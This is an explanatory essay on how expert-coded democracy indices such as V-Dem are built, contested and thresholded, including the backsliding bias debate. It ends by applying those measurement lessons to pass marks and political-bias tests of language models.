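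The other assumption, vignette equivalence, is that everyone understands the level described in a vignette in the same way, apart from random error. It fails if some respondents think of influence through elections and others think of influence through personal connections. It also presupposes that the concept has one coherent meaning across the groups being compared. Without such a meaning, King and colleagues say, no procedure can produce comparable scores. Vignettes can therefore correct for differences in strictness but cannot settle what a contested concept means. V-Dem partly avoids this difficulty by asking narrow questions.

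The method can help even when its assumptions do not hold perfectly. A person's rating of the real case combines the true level with that person's scale habit, while their rating of a vignette reveals the habit. *Anchoring Vignettes* points out that if the habit differs between the two ratings, only the difference remains as an error after the correction. Because the same person gives both ratings, this difference will usually be smaller than the original error. The correction makes the rating less accurate only when the difference is larger than the original error.

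V-Dem has used vignettes in every round of its survey since 2016. They describe imaginary countries without names or dates. Their writers aim to place each one near the boundary between two answers, where coders' ratings reveal most about their thresholds. Nearly 80% of returning coders have often rated them, though coders may opt out. After looking for vignettes that experts ranked inconsistently, V-Dem replaced the worst performers, about a fifth of the total, in 2018.

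Political scientists have also used vignettes to check ratings of left and right. In the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, where experts place political parties on ideological scales, the vignettes describe invented parties. *Anchoring the Experts* (2014), a study of the 2010 survey, found limited evidence that experts in different European countries used the economic left–right scale differently. That result may not extend beyond Europe, and De la Cerda and colleagues note that systematic checks are still scarce in the rest of the world.

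### How much does the model improve on an average?

Real ratings cannot show whether the model or the average comes closer to the truth, because nobody knows the true values. Marquardt and Pemstein therefore simulated ratings, using the average ratings for political killings as the true values and keeping the real pattern of which experts rated which countries. They ran the simulation under 21 conditions, combining three degrees of variation in coder reliability with seven patterns of scale use. In some patterns, a coder was equally strict at every threshold, while in others the coder's thresholds varied separately.

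Marquardt and Pemstein compared the average with six versions of the item response model, some of which left out personal thresholds or discrimination parameters. When coders were equally reliable and used the scale in the same way, the full model did about as well as the average. As the differences between coders grew, the full model did better than the average, and it kept this advantage even when reliability varied so much that about 18% of the simulated coders tended to give worse countries better ratings. A simpler version did best when coders differed in strictness by a very large and uniform amount, which Marquardt and Pemstein consider unlikely.

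They also varied the links between countries. All the methods improved when coders overlapped more. Even with no coders in common, the model did better than the average, but its errors were still large when coders differed greatly in strictness.

In these simulations, coders made errors in much the way the model assumes. Marquardt and Pemstein (2021) tried several other assumptions in *Estimating latent traits from expert surveys*. The average again did about as well as the best models when coders made small errors, and worse when they made large ones. A model that assumes each coder shifts and stretches the scale evenly did about as well as the item response model when both models grouped similar coders. The median did poorly under most assumptions, so ignoring extreme ratings does not work as well as modelling them.

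For the real ratings of political killings, the choice of method affects the details more than the overall picture. The 2018 comparison found correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 between the average and the various item response models, though some rank correlations were as low as 0.72. The item response models also gave narrower uncertainty ranges than the averages, whose ranges often covered most of the scale. The models are therefore most worth using when the exact order of countries matters, or when someone wants to know whether a change is real.

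### What happens to a principled minority?

The model estimates a coder's reliability from how closely that coder's ratings follow those of others who rate the same cases. Suppose five experts rate political killings in a country where militias also kill opponents. Four count only killings by the police and army. The fifth also counts killings by the militias, believing the state directs them.

If killings by the militias and by the army rise and fall together, the fifth expert gives lower ratings throughout. The model treats this as strictness and adjusts the expert's thresholds. It cannot separate strictness from a difference in perception, because its formula depends only on the gap between the threshold and the perceived value. A coder who perceives every case as 0.8 worse gives the same ratings as one whose thresholds are 0.8 higher. The fifth expert still influences the estimated changes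 over time, but the score does not reflect the expert's view that the country is worse than the others think.

If the militias kill more when the army kills less, the fifth expert's ratings will move out of step with the rest. The model will treat this as random error and lower that expert's β. Suppose that in one year the other four experts perceive a value of +1 and the fifth perceives −1, with a starting value of zero. If all five have a β of 1, the estimate is 3/6, or 0.5. If the fifth expert's β falls to nearly zero, the estimate rises to about 4/5, or 0.8. The model does not allow β to be negative, so an expert whose ratings consistently move in the opposite direction from the others' ends up with almost no influence.

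The argument for this weighting is that coders who diverge from their colleagues are often careless or poorly informed. Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2019) tested it in *What makes experts reliable?*, using six randomly selected V-Dem questions. Experts who said they were more confident tended to have higher discrimination parameters (β). So did those who varied their ratings more, which may be a sign of attentiveness. Experts who had called Sweden undemocratic or North Korea democratic tended to have lower parameters on four of the six questions. These results suggest that β partly reflects knowledge and care.

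The same study checked whether the model might unfairly penalise some groups of experts. Most V-Dem experts are men, so if women judged differently, the model could treat an equally valid view as error. The researchers found only small and inconsistent differences between women and men. They also found no consistent penalty for experts who did not consider electoral democracy important to democracy. This is the closest the study comes to testing how the model treats experts who disagree about the concept itself.

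This is reassuring about V-Dem's narrow questions, but it is weaker evidence about broad ones. An unusual view of democracy may hardly affect how someone rates the harassment of journalists, but it would certainly affect their direct rating of how democratic a country is. The study also did not compare experts by party or ideology.

One safeguard is to run the model again with the same β for every coder. In the 2018 simulations, this reduced accuracy only slightly unless coders varied greatly in reliability. If the two versions give a country different scores, researchers can check which coders had less influence when β varied and ask them for their reasons. The answers may show that a coder was careless, or that the question has a second defensible reading that deserves its own score.

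### Errors that every coder shares

The model can detect coders' mistakes only through their disagreements. Suppose two countries have a true value of 0.4, but every coder perceives one of them as 0.5 higher because its government is friendly to their own. Their ratings of that country will match those unbiased coders would give a country at 0.9, so the model will estimate 0.9. Adding more coders with the same bias only makes the estimate look more certain.

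Personal thresholds do not help when a coder is lenient towards allies and strict towards rivals, because the model gives each coder one set of thresholds for all countries. Bollen and Paxton built their model of the Freedom House ratings to look for leanings of this kind, while Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge that their model largely assumes that coders have none. V-Dem's vignettes would not reveal the problem either. They describe unnamed, imaginary countries, so coders could rate them all impartially and still favour their allies when rating real countries.

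Like Bollen and Paxton, Marquardt and Pemstein favour choosing coders whose biases differ, but they add that this is difficult to do and to check. Once the ratings have been collected, finding an error that the coders share requires evidence from outside the panel, such as recorded facts that the ratings should match or the judgements of people with different loyalties.

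## Can a whole panel of experts share a bias without anyone noticing?

A statistical model that learns from coders' disagreements cannot detect an error they all share. In 2024 political scientists argued over whether such an error had distorted the best-known ratings of democracy. Both V-Dem and Freedom House showed democracy declining worldwide during the 2010s. Little and Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, asked whether democracy had declined or only the experts' judgments of it had changed.

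The disputed decline in democracy is small if every country counts equally. V-Dem's 2023 report put the level of democracy enjoyed by the average world citizen back at that of 1986, but that figure weights countries by population, so India and a few other large countries strongly affect it. The unweighted decline lies within V-Dem's own margin of uncertainty, so a small shift in the experts' standards could account for all of it.

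### What Little and Meng counted

Little and Meng call an indicator objective if several qualified experts with the necessary information would all give the same answer. The winner's share of the vote meets this standard, but whether an election was "free and fair" does not. They used a fairly minimal definition of democracy, centred on free and fair elections whose losers accept the result, and collected indicators that mostly cover 1980 to about 2020.

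| Indicator | Trend |
| --- | --- |
| Incumbent party loses | More often from 1980 to 2000, no clear pattern since |
| Winner's share of votes or seats | Falling, so winners have become less dominant |
| Several parties can compete (0 to 1) | From about 0.7 to 0.95 in the 1990s, then stable |
| Constitutional limits on leaders | Flat or slightly rising in recent decades |
| Leaders evading term limits, 2000–2018 | 60 attempts in 234 cases, 34 successful, no clear trend |
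| Journalists jailed | Rising since about 2000 |
| Journalists murdered | Falling since about 2008 |

The argument for focusing on elections is that leaders ban parties, control the media and fill election commissions with loyalists to stay in office. If more leaders were succeeding at this, incumbents should be losing less often.

Little and Meng also averaged twelve indicators into one index, leaving out the data on journalists and on attempts to evade term limits. The index generally kept rising after 2000, while the expert ratings slipped. With countries weighted by population, the index fell from about 2018, but most of that fall disappears without India and China. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024) used a different method to build democracy scores from observable indicators and found no change or at most a modest decline.

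### Gloomier experts or subtler leaders?

One explanation is that the experts changed. Coders everywhere may have read more about democratic decline, or begun to judge the same conduct more harshly. In Little and Meng's formal model, such a shift adds directly to the real trend:

change in average score = real change + change in shared bias

If every coder becomes 0.05 harsher while democracy stays the same, the average score falls by 0.05, just as it would if democracy had declined by that much. V-Dem's measurement model cannot distinguish the two cases because it assumes that each coder's strictness stays constant over time.

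Treisman (2024), in *Psychological Biases and Democratic Anxiety*, suggests why people might overestimate the danger to democracy. Coups and stolen elections are vivid, so they come to mind easily and seem likely. People also remember the warning signs that preceded past disasters but forget how often the same signs led to nothing, and they give bad news more weight than good news. Treisman presents these as plausible hypotheses and offers no evidence that they caused the present alarm.

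The other explanation is that leaders replaced blatant violations, such as banning the opposition, with subtler ones that experts can recognise but simple counts miss. Little and Meng accept that both explanations may be partly true, but think coder bias probably accounts for some of the gap. If leaders had become better at subtle manipulation, they should be winning more elections by larger margins, and they are not. Press and scholarly attention to backsliding also grew far more steeply than the expert ratings fell.

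Neither argument is decisive. Real events could have driven both the coverage and the ratings. Little and Meng acknowledge that election results also depend on how well governments perform. Suppose voters in fair elections would have removed a third of governments in 2000 but would remove half today, because governments have become less popular. If manipulation keeps those additional governments in office, turnover stays at a third even though elections have become much less fair. Little and Meng know of no evidence that this has happened, but they could not detect it with their data.

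### Are the "objective" indicators objective?

Knutsen, Marquardt and other V-Dem researchers (2024) replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, arguing that seemingly factual indicators contain hidden judgements, such as how to count independents, which round of an election to use and what to do when sources conflict. Several of Little and Meng's indicators come from NELDA, a dataset on national elections. For about a fifth of its cases, NELDA reports how often two coders agreed. Agreement averaged 83% but ranged from 58% to 98% across indicators, so some fall well short of Little and Meng's own test.

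Perfect agreement would not make an indicator valid. Knutsen and colleagues give the example of counting every country with "democratic" in its name as a democracy, which would include North Korea. An indicator can also become less valid over time. Once researchers publish a statistical test for invented vote counts, officials can learn to invent numbers that pass it.

Low thresholds are a more serious problem for Little and Meng's data. On one of their scales, a legislature gets the top mark for competitiveness if the largest party holds less than 75% of the seats, so a government could do a lot of damage to democracy without losing a point. China scores a perfect 1.00 on the combined index from 1982 to 2017, including the year of the Tiananmen Square massacre, because it has only four available indicators, all easy to satisfy. Turkey scores highest in 1980, the year the army seized power.

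Little and Meng (2024) reply in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* that they built the index to summarise world trends and had warned against using it to score single countries. That is fair, but if country scores barely respond to repression, their average will not respond much either. Missing data may add to the problem. Knutsen and colleagues found that 43% of the country-years lack at least a quarter of the indicators, and that gaps are more common where democracy was declining. However, they measured that decline with V-Dem's index, the measure whose bias is in question.

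The rejoinder is stronger on the distinction between expert ratings and factual variables. V-Dem's own model allows for random error in the ratings but not in the factual variables. Little and Meng find it puzzling that V-Dem's leaders object to a distinction they already make under other names in their own data. They also point out that none of the people who replied disputes their main finding, that measures of electoral competition have not declined. Anyone who believes that leaders have weakened civil liberties still has to explain why those leaders are not staying in power longer. Little and Meng themselves suggest that voters may punish the attempt.

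### Looking for pessimism among the coders

Knutsen and colleagues also looked for traces of what they call "bad-vibes bias". If general gloom had lowered the ratings, they should have fallen in nearly every country and on nearly every question. Between 2012 and 2022, V-Dem's electoral index fell significantly in 32 countries, rose significantly in 11, and showed no significant change in more than 100. Where it fell, ratings of censorship, free expression and the repression of civic groups had often dropped, while ratings of matters such as vote buying were the least likely to drop. This difference is probably the best evidence against general gloom, since experts judge both kinds of question. It also fits Little and Meng's finding that elections have held up. It is weaker evidence against a bias that follows the news, because experts might become harsher only about the countries and abuses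 that journalists write about most.

V-Dem lets experts revise their old ratings when they return each year, so coders who had grown stricter might go back and lower their scores for earlier years. Fewer than 1.4% of experts changed their scores on any given question in 2019 or later, and those who did showed no consistent move towards pessimism. But a coder can rate recent years more harshly without revising earlier ratings. Knutsen and colleagues concede that if all the experts on a country became stricter at the same time for some years, V-Dem's model probably could not correct for it.

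Other evidence comes from Bright Line Watch, a group that regularly asks political scientists at American universities to rate democracy from 0 to 100. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* (Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by members of the group, tests whether immersion in alarming news makes experts gloomy. If it does, the most immersed should give the lowest ratings. In October 2022, experts who did not use Twitter rated American democracy at 65 on average. Those who used it but did not regularly post about democracy gave 68, and those who did so at least weekly gave 66. Experts who took part in many surveys were no gloomier than those who took part in few.

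A 2023 survey asked 544 of these experts whether they had ever coded for V-Dem. The 60 who had been invited to do so rated 12 of 13 countries as more democratic, on average, than the others did, though most of the differences were too small to be conclusive. V-Dem therefore does not seem to recruit unusually pessimistic political scientists. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues say this comparison cannot show whether political scientists as a whole are too pessimistic. Their surveys also began only in 2017, after the suspected bias would have begun.

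The experts rated American democracy about 10 points higher than the public did, which is evidence that they were not unusually pessimistic. But when both groups judged the country on 30 democratic principles, the experts' pattern of answers correlated at about 0.80 with that of Democrats throughout. The correlation with Republicans was moderate at first, fell sharply from late 2019 and again after the 2020 election, then partly recovered. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues think their experts probably lean Democratic, but the correlations fit equally well with another possibility they raise, that Democrats simply judged more accurately.

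Later ratings have not resolved this. The New Republic's *A Shocking Third Report Gives U.S. Democracy Another Terrible Score* reports that the experts' average had dropped from 67 in December 2024 to 57 by 2026. A simple partisan reflex, with a Democratic-leaning panel marking the country down under a Republican president, does not explain the drop well, because the ratings had stayed between 60 and 70 through both Donald Trump's first term and Joe Biden's presidency.

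### An experiment on V-Dem's own experts

All these studies compare experts who already differ, and Little and Meng object that none tests the bias they proposed. They liken the problem to drawing causal conclusions from observational data, where an unmeasured factor may always be responsible. Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues therefore ran an experiment, reported in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (2025). They invited V-Dem's 2024 coders to take a short extra survey, and 334 of the 1,681 eligible experts did. Of these, 88% thought democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade.

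The experiment varied the order of the questions. About half of the experts first gave their impression of the trend in world democracy, and then of the trends in democracy and restaurant quality in their main country of expertise. The others answered the questions about that country first. If pessimism about world democracy affects judgements of a particular country, the experts who were asked about the world first should judge the trend in their country's democracy more negatively. Restaurant quality served as a comparison, since world democracy should have no bearing on it.

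| Trend in the expert's own country (0 = substantial decline, 1 = substantial increase) | Own country first | World first | Difference (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Democracy | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.02) |
| Restaurant quality | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |

The difference for democracy could easily be due to chance, while the one for restaurants probably is not. Marquardt and colleagues infer that thinking about the world can lower experts' mood but that this does not affect their judgments of the subject they know best. However, the two effects do not differ significantly, so the experiment does not establish that mood affects experts' judgments less in their own subject.

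The result makes a large effect of question order unlikely. With this sample, the experiment had an 87% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.10 but only a 34% chance of detecting one of 0.05. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of exposure to bad news. The opening question gave the experts no new information, and most of them were already pessimistic when they began, as Marquardt and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment also measured the experts' general impression of a trend, while V-Dem's coders answer specific questions with worded categories.

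Marquardt and colleagues compared the survey answers with how each expert's V-Dem ratings had changed between 2012 and 2023. Experts' views of their own country predicted these changes better than their views of the world did. On the liberal democracy questions, moving from the most pessimistic to the most optimistic view of the world was associated with a difference of 0.09 in the rating change, where 1 is a move from the bottom answer to the top. They consider this difference small.

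The association is small compared with the whole scale, but not compared with the disputed decline. The average expert's view of the world was 0.18, which is 0.32 below the neutral point. Multiplying 0.32 by 0.09 gives about 0.03, and these experts' ratings fell by 0.03 on average. If pessimism about the world caused the whole association, it would be large enough to account for the entire fall. But the causation may well run the other way, since an expert who watches one country deteriorate may conclude that the world is deteriorating too.

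Only a fifth of the eligible experts took part. They were no more or less likely than the rest to work on a declining country, and their past ratings were no more negative, but this check covers only the traits that V-Dem records. Several of the researchers also belong to V-Dem and have an interest in the answer. But they registered most of their analyses in advance and consulted their critics, including Little, who helped choose the criteria for the questions most vulnerable to bias, and Meng, who warned that the treatment might be weak.

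### What "objective" can mean

Both sides appeal to objectivity. In *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science*, the philosopher of science Sharon Crasnow (2025) separates three things they might mean. Agent objectivity belongs to people, such as coders who keep their feelings and loyalties out of their judgements. Methodological objectivity belongs to procedures, such as checks on whether coders agree. Ontological objectivity belongs to the result, and means that it measures democracy accurately. Little and Meng doubt the coders and V-Dem defends its procedures, but everyone wants to know whether the scores are accurate.

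Crasnow argues that no single indicator can be the foundation for an answer, and compares the problem to the history of the thermometer. Scientists needed to know how temperature relates to pressure and volume before they could calibrate a thermometer, but they needed thermometers to find out. They began with imperfect instruments and used the results to correct them. Similarly, Crasnow says a measure of democracy is objective to the extent that it fits with theory, other observations and successful research. For example, many scholars hold that democracies do not go to war with one another, so a new measure that showed them doing so would need a convincing explanation.

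This account describes well how researchers come to trust a measure, but it offers limited protection against a bias shared by a whole discipline. If the same community writes the theories, supplies the coders and judges the research, the parts may fit together because they share an error. Crasnow does not claim that the account vindicates V-Dem or settles whether democracy is eroding, but it does show that disputes over how to measure democracy are partly disputes about values.

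### Choosing the outside evidence

Evidence can reveal a shared bias if the suspected influence does not affect it and it changes when the thing being measured changes. If the suspicion is that gloomy news about democratic decline has swayed the experts, election results meet the first condition, because such news does not alter the official record of who won. Whether they meet the second depends on how democracy is defined. Someone who defines it by competitive elections will see steady turnover as a sign that the experts were too gloomy, while someone who puts free expression first will look at the rising number of jailed journalists and conclude that the experts were right.

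Facts outside elections also need interpretation. Little and Meng suggest that jailings may have risen and murders fallen because dictators have softened their methods, which could be seen as a slight improvement. *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* responded to the dispute by using language models to do the coding, but models that learned from the same news and scholarship may not provide independent evidence.

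Another approach is to have new coders rate old years. Since 2020 V-Dem has asked newly recruited experts to rate selected dates back to 1900, mainly to give them a longer historical perspective. If they rated 1995 more harshly than earlier coders had, while relying on the same facts, standards would have risen. Deciding which standard was biased would still require a definition of democracy. A coder in 1900 might not have considered it undemocratic to deny women the vote, and later coders are stricter because most people now think democracy requires women's suffrage.

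If all the raters on a panel take one side's political assumptions for granted, they can make the same error without noticing. Testers can recruit raters with other loyalties, and they can also count things that need little judgement, such as how often a model refuses requests from each side. Refusal counts are evidence of bias only for people who think fairness requires treating those requests alike, so testers should state their definition of fairness before choosing the check. They can also store a model's answers and show the identical text to a new panel some years later. If the new panel finds the answers more slanted, the change must lie in the raters or in what they know.

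## When should a matter of degree be cut into categories?

V-Dem rates countries on scales from 0 to 1, but its 2026 report made headlines because it no longer classified the United States as a "liberal democracy". Someone who hears only the category can't tell whether the country's score fell a long way or slipped just below the cutoff. Tests of language models create the same problem when they turn graded scores into passes and failures.

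### Can a country be half-democratic?

Adam Przeworski and his co-authors hold that a regime is not democratic to any degree unless it fills its executive and legislature through contested elections. Collier and Adcock (1999), in *Democracy and Dichotomies*, quote their view that regimes "cannot be half-democratic: there is a natural zero point". Przeworski and his co-authors compare democracy to pregnancy, which can be more or less advanced but never partial. In their view, researchers can rank democracies against one another but cannot call one dictatorship more democratic than another. If a case seems borderline, they attribute this to bad classification rules or missing information.

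The political theorist Giovanni Sartori reached a similar conclusion by describing political systems as "bounded wholes". Collier and Adcock find this argument incomplete and suggest completing it by showing that the absence of one feature cancels the meaning of the others. For example, in several Latin American countries, the armed forces kept control of some areas of policy after elections resumed. If an elected government has no real power, its election does not make the country partly democratic, because voters have chosen people who cannot govern. But the argument does not work for every feature. Scholars considered applying it to elected presidents who bypass their legislatures, but mostly kept counting those countries as democracies.

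Kenneth Bollen and Robert Jackman take the opposite view, that "democracy is always a matter of degree". They add that many countries have no single date on which democracy began. Robert Dahl also objected on moral grounds, because regimes below any threshold vary enormously and a yes-or-no measure puts a repressive government that is opening up in the same class as one that is becoming harsher.

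Collier and Adcock think the concept alone can't settle the dispute. They argue that how researchers define and measure democracy should "depend in part on what they are going to do with it". A study of transitions to democracy needs a threshold, because without one the transitions can't be dated. A comparison of presidential and parliamentary democracies needs a list of democracies. If a theory holds that democracies avoid war with countries they recognise as democratic, the threshold should be where the leaders of those democracies would put it. *Ordinal Versions of V-Dem's Indices* makes a similar case for cutting V-Dem's scores into ordered categories to study how long democracies survive.

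A single threshold can also hide results. Collier and Adcock cite work by Zachary Elkins, who found that a graded measure of regime type shows gradual effects on whether countries start wars, which a yes-or-no measure misses.

The choice also depends on how the cases are distributed. If nearly every country is clearly democratic or clearly not, two categories describe them well, and Przeworski and his co-authors argue that they even produce less error than a finer scale. If many countries are in the middle, two categories hide most of the differences. Samuel Huntington used a dichotomy in 1991, but by 1996 he saw a need for a continuum because more countries had moved into the middle. Only a graded measure can show which situation applies, which is a good reason to collect graded scores first and cut them into categories later, since the scores can't be recovered from the categories.

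### Regimes of the World

The categories in V-Dem's annual report come from *Regimes of the World (RoW)* (Lührmann, Tannenberg and Lindberg, 2018), a four-class scheme built on V-Dem's data.

| Category | Requirements |
| --- | --- |
| Closed autocracy | No multiparty elections for the chief executive or the legislature |
| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections for both, but the country fails at least one test for democracy |
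| Electoral democracy | Elections are multiparty in practice, and free and fair (each above 2 on a scale of 0 to 4), and the electoral index is above 0.5 |
| Liberal democracy | All of the above, plus predictable law enforcement and access to justice for men and for women (each above 3 out of 4), and a liberal component above 0.8 |

The scheme combines elements from both sides of the debate, using graded indices alongside separate requirements that are necessary conditions. A country with an electoral index of 0.6 still counts as an autocracy if its elections are not free and fair.

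Lührmann and her co-authors call the cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.8 arbitrary, though the first follows a convention. Coppedge and colleagues describe 0.5 as the level above which people tend to consider a country an electoral democracy in a minimal sense. Other projects have no agreed cut-offs either. Lührmann and colleagues cite a review that found at least 14 ways of using Freedom House's ratings to identify democracies, and at least 18 for Polity's.

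They also changed their rules after seeing the results. An earlier version had no separate requirements for law enforcement and access to justice, and it classed Hungary and Tunisia in 2016 as liberal democracies, along with the United States before the civil rights reforms of the 1960s. Checking rules against familiar cases is sensible, but it means the scheme agrees with expert opinion partly because its rules were adjusted to fit.

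Its main innovation is to mark doubtful cases with a plus or minus sign when V-Dem's uncertainty range for a country's score crosses a boundary. Macedonia's electoral index was 0.53 in 2016, just enough for an electoral democracy, but its range extended down to 0.48, so Lührmann and colleagues marked it as a possible autocracy. Almost 30% of countries had a plus or minus sign that year. For 2025, Nord and colleagues count 87 democracies but say the number could be from 74 to 95.

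These marks reflect uncertainty about the scores, not about where the boundaries belong. Lührmann and colleagues compared their line between democracy and autocracy with six other measures, each of which agreed with it in 88% to 93% of cases. Leaving out the marked countries raised agreement with every measure, but some disagreements remained because the measures use different rules. Botswana was a liberal democracy in this scheme in the late 1990s, but an autocracy under a measure that requires a change of ruling party. Singapore is an autocracy under both. Its electoral index of 0.43 makes it an electoral autocracy in this scheme, and the uncertainty range around that score does not reach the boundary with democracy.

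### The United States in 2025

The American electoral index of 0.74 is still far above the 0.5 needed for an electoral democracy. The country lost its place among the liberal democracies after more than 50 years because its liberal component fell to 0.75, and the scheme requires more than 0.8. The classification does not directly use the overall liberal index of 0.57, so that score does not mean the country is just above the line for democracy.

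The liberal component is roughly the average of three parts. In 2025 these were 0.61 for the legislature's constraints on the executive, 0.84 for the courts' constraints, and 0.82 for civil liberties and equality before the law. The legislative score had been 0.86 a year earlier. If it had stayed there, the average would have been 0.84 and the country would have passed this test. It might still have failed another, because the ratings for law enforcement and access to justice also fell.

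Nord and colleagues give the United States a plus sign, meaning that it could still belong to the higher category. V-Dem's data therefore show more clearly that American democracy declined than that it crossed this line. The plus sign appears in the table of countries, but the summary at the front of the report states the loss of status without qualification. The share of people in Western Europe and North America who live in liberal democracies also fell from 82% to 42% in a year, mostly because the United States changed category.

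Other projects put the United States in different categories. Freedom House still puts it in the highest of its three classes, "Free". Polity gave it a score of +5 in 2020, one point below its range for democracies, while Regimes of the World classed it as a liberal democracy that year. Nord and colleagues say others share their assessment and cite the political scientist Steven Levitsky. He agrees with V-Dem that democracy has declined sharply, but he says the country now has some type of authoritarian government, whereas V-Dem classes it as a democracy.

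Some of the criticism comes from within V-Dem. In a commentary in the same report, four of the project's five principal investigators call the American decline "the big story" of the year and stand by the data. They object to the emphasis on categories, whose boundaries they consider arbitrary, because countries in the same category can be quite different and countries in neighbouring ones quite similar. In the 2025 table, for example, the United States shares a category with Fiji, which is marked as a possible autocracy, but not with Italy, a liberal democracy that could belong to the category below. V-Dem's steering committee has not endorsed the scheme.

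The defence is that many research questions need clear categories, and that "liberal democracy" describes something real. A liberal democracy is supposed to have a legislature that restrains the executive, and V-Dem's experts now think Congress is unlikely to investigate illegal or unconstitutional conduct by the administration. A reader may learn more from that than from a 0.18 drop on an index.

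Categories are also easy to misreport. Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* correctly says that V-Dem still considers the United States an electoral democracy with free and fair elections, but also describes it as slipping towards a "democratic grey zone". V-Dem uses that label for democracies that might really be autocracies, whereas the United States is near the boundary with liberal democracy. Abramsky (2026) reports the change under the headline *The Rapid and “Unprecedented” Collapse of American Democracy*, which could suggest that the country is no longer a democracy.

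### A pass mark for even-handedness

Suppose a test scores each pair of answers from 0 (very unequal treatment of the two sides) to 1 (equal treatment). Two models each answer 100 pairs of prompts. Model A scores 0.55 on every pair, while Model B scores 0.95 on half and 0.15 on the other half.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean score | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Pairs that pass at 0.5 | 100% | 50% |
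| Pairs that pass at 0.6 | 0% | 50% |

For the same set of answers, Model A looks twice as even-handed as Model B when the pass mark is 0.5, but when it is raised to 0.6, Model A looks as though it never treats the two sides fairly.

The mean doesn't show this because it equals the pass rate averaged over every possible pass mark from 0 to 1. All of Model A's pairs pass at marks up to 0.55 and none pass above that, so its mean is 0.55. All of Model B's pairs pass at marks up to 0.15 and half pass from there to 0.95, so its mean is 0.15 + ½ × 0.80, which is also 0.55.

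Model B's scores form two separate clusters, so a pass mark describes them well. Any mark between 0.15 and 0.95 gives the same result. Model A's scores are all close to the mark, so small errors can change whether a pair passes. If the grader's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, Model A will pass about 69% of pairs at a mark of 0.5 and about 31% at 0.6, while Model B will pass about 50% at either mark.

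Which model is better depends on its use. Model A is mediocre on every topic. If Model B's low scores are all on immigration, someone who asks only about taxes will find it excellent, while a newsroom covering the border should avoid it. The scores also don't show which side received the worse answers. A model with 50 failures that all disadvantage conservatives has a different problem from one with 25 failures against each side, but both can have the same mean and pass rate.

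### Publishing scores and making decisions

The published results of a bias test should include the distribution of scores, broken down by topic and by which side did worse. If the test uses a pass mark, they should also include the mark, the reason for it and the results at several other marks. Collier and Adcock strongly endorse reporting alternative thresholds in research on democracy. Similarly, Nord and colleagues list 44 countries as becoming more autocratic, generally after a fall of more than 0.1 on the electoral index, and then identify 24 "near misses" with falls of between 0.05 and 0.1.

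Testers should also choose the pass mark before they see the scores. Otherwise the developer of Model A has an obvious reason to prefer 0.5 to 0.6.

Tying a pass mark to outside judgements makes it less arbitrary. Lührmann and colleagues describe how Michael Wahman, Jan Teorell and Axel Hadenius did this for a combined Freedom House and Polity scale. They averaged countries' scores just after democracy began and just before it broke down, using five existing yes-or-no measures of democracy to date these changes. This gave a cut-off of 7, and they advised users to check their results at 6.5 and 7.5. Testers of language models could ask readers from both sides which pairs of answers they consider unfair, then set the pass mark at the score below which complaints become common.

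Some decisions do require a plain category. A government agency either buys a model or does not, however finely the test measures even-handedness. The agency can set its rule by comparing the costs of its possible mistakes. Suppose that buying a model that falls short of its standard would be three times as costly as rejecting one that meets it. If p is the probability that the model meets the standard, buying has the lower expected cost when

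3 × (1 − p) < p

which means that p must be above 0.75. To estimate p, the agency needs the scores and their uncertainty, because a certificate that says only "passed" could describe a model far above the mark or one barely over it. If p is close to 0.75, more testing may be worth the delay.

The agency can also combine an average with a minimum, as Regimes of the World does with its indices and separate requirements. If it requires a mean above 0.5 and no pair below 0.3, it will accept Model A and reject Model B. Another agency that needs help only with the topics on which Model B scores 0.95 could reasonably use the same published results to choose Model B over Model A.

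## What do existing tests of language models count as political bias?

Published tests define political bias in different ways, so an agency that has settled on a pass mark still has to choose a test. In some, a model counts as biased if its answers to a political questionnaire lean left or right. Others measure one-sided conduct within an answer, unequal help to users on opposing sides, or whether answers give only one side's arguments. A model can therefore do well on one test and badly on another without either test being wrong.

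### Distance from the centre

The simplest approach is to give a model a political quiz written for people. One example is the Political Compass Test, which has been online since 2001. Respondents choose "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree" for each of 62 propositions, with no neutral option. The website then places them on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian, each running from −10 to +10. This approach treats distance from the centre of the axes as bias, but that point may not match the centre of opinion in any actual public.

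The website keeps its scoring formula secret. For *Navigating the digital spectrum*, researchers submitted 372 sets of random answers and worked out the formula from the scores that came back. It is a simple sum:

score on an axis = constant + sum of the weights of the chosen answers

Weights fitted to 322 of the sets predicted the scores of the other 50 with a typical error of about 0.003 points. Eighteen propositions affect only the economic score, 43 affect only the social score, and one, about restricting multinationals that would create monopolies, affects neither. Because so few propositions are economic, each carries a large weight. Moving from one extreme answer to the other on an economic proposition changes the economic score by 1.11 points on average, while the same move on a social proposition changes the social score by 0.47.

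These weights make a single run of the test hard to interpret. Random answers produce economic scores with a standard deviation of about 2 points, so a model that answers at random will score at least two points left or right of centre roughly a third of the time. On the social axis, giving the same answer to every item is a bigger problem than answering at random. Agreement moves the social score one way on 12 items and the other way on 31, so a model that strongly disagrees with everything scores as markedly authoritarian. The economic items split nine to nine, so giving the same answer throughout has no effect on the economic score.

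The study tested eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families, ranging from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters (a rough measure of model size). The researchers drew 300 configurations at a time, varying the language, the introduction, the wording of the instruction, and the labels and order of the options. Most models leaned towards the libertarian left on average. Switching between the 14 languages often moved a coordinate by 0.5 to 0.8 points, a small shift on a 20-point scale but enough to reorder models with similar scores. The researchers think these shifts are mostly drift in the measurement. A model told to answer as a libertarian leftist usually stayed nearer to that corner than to the opposite one, whatever the language.

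Making the larger models always give their most probable answer left the overall variability of their scores about the same, because the scores became more sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

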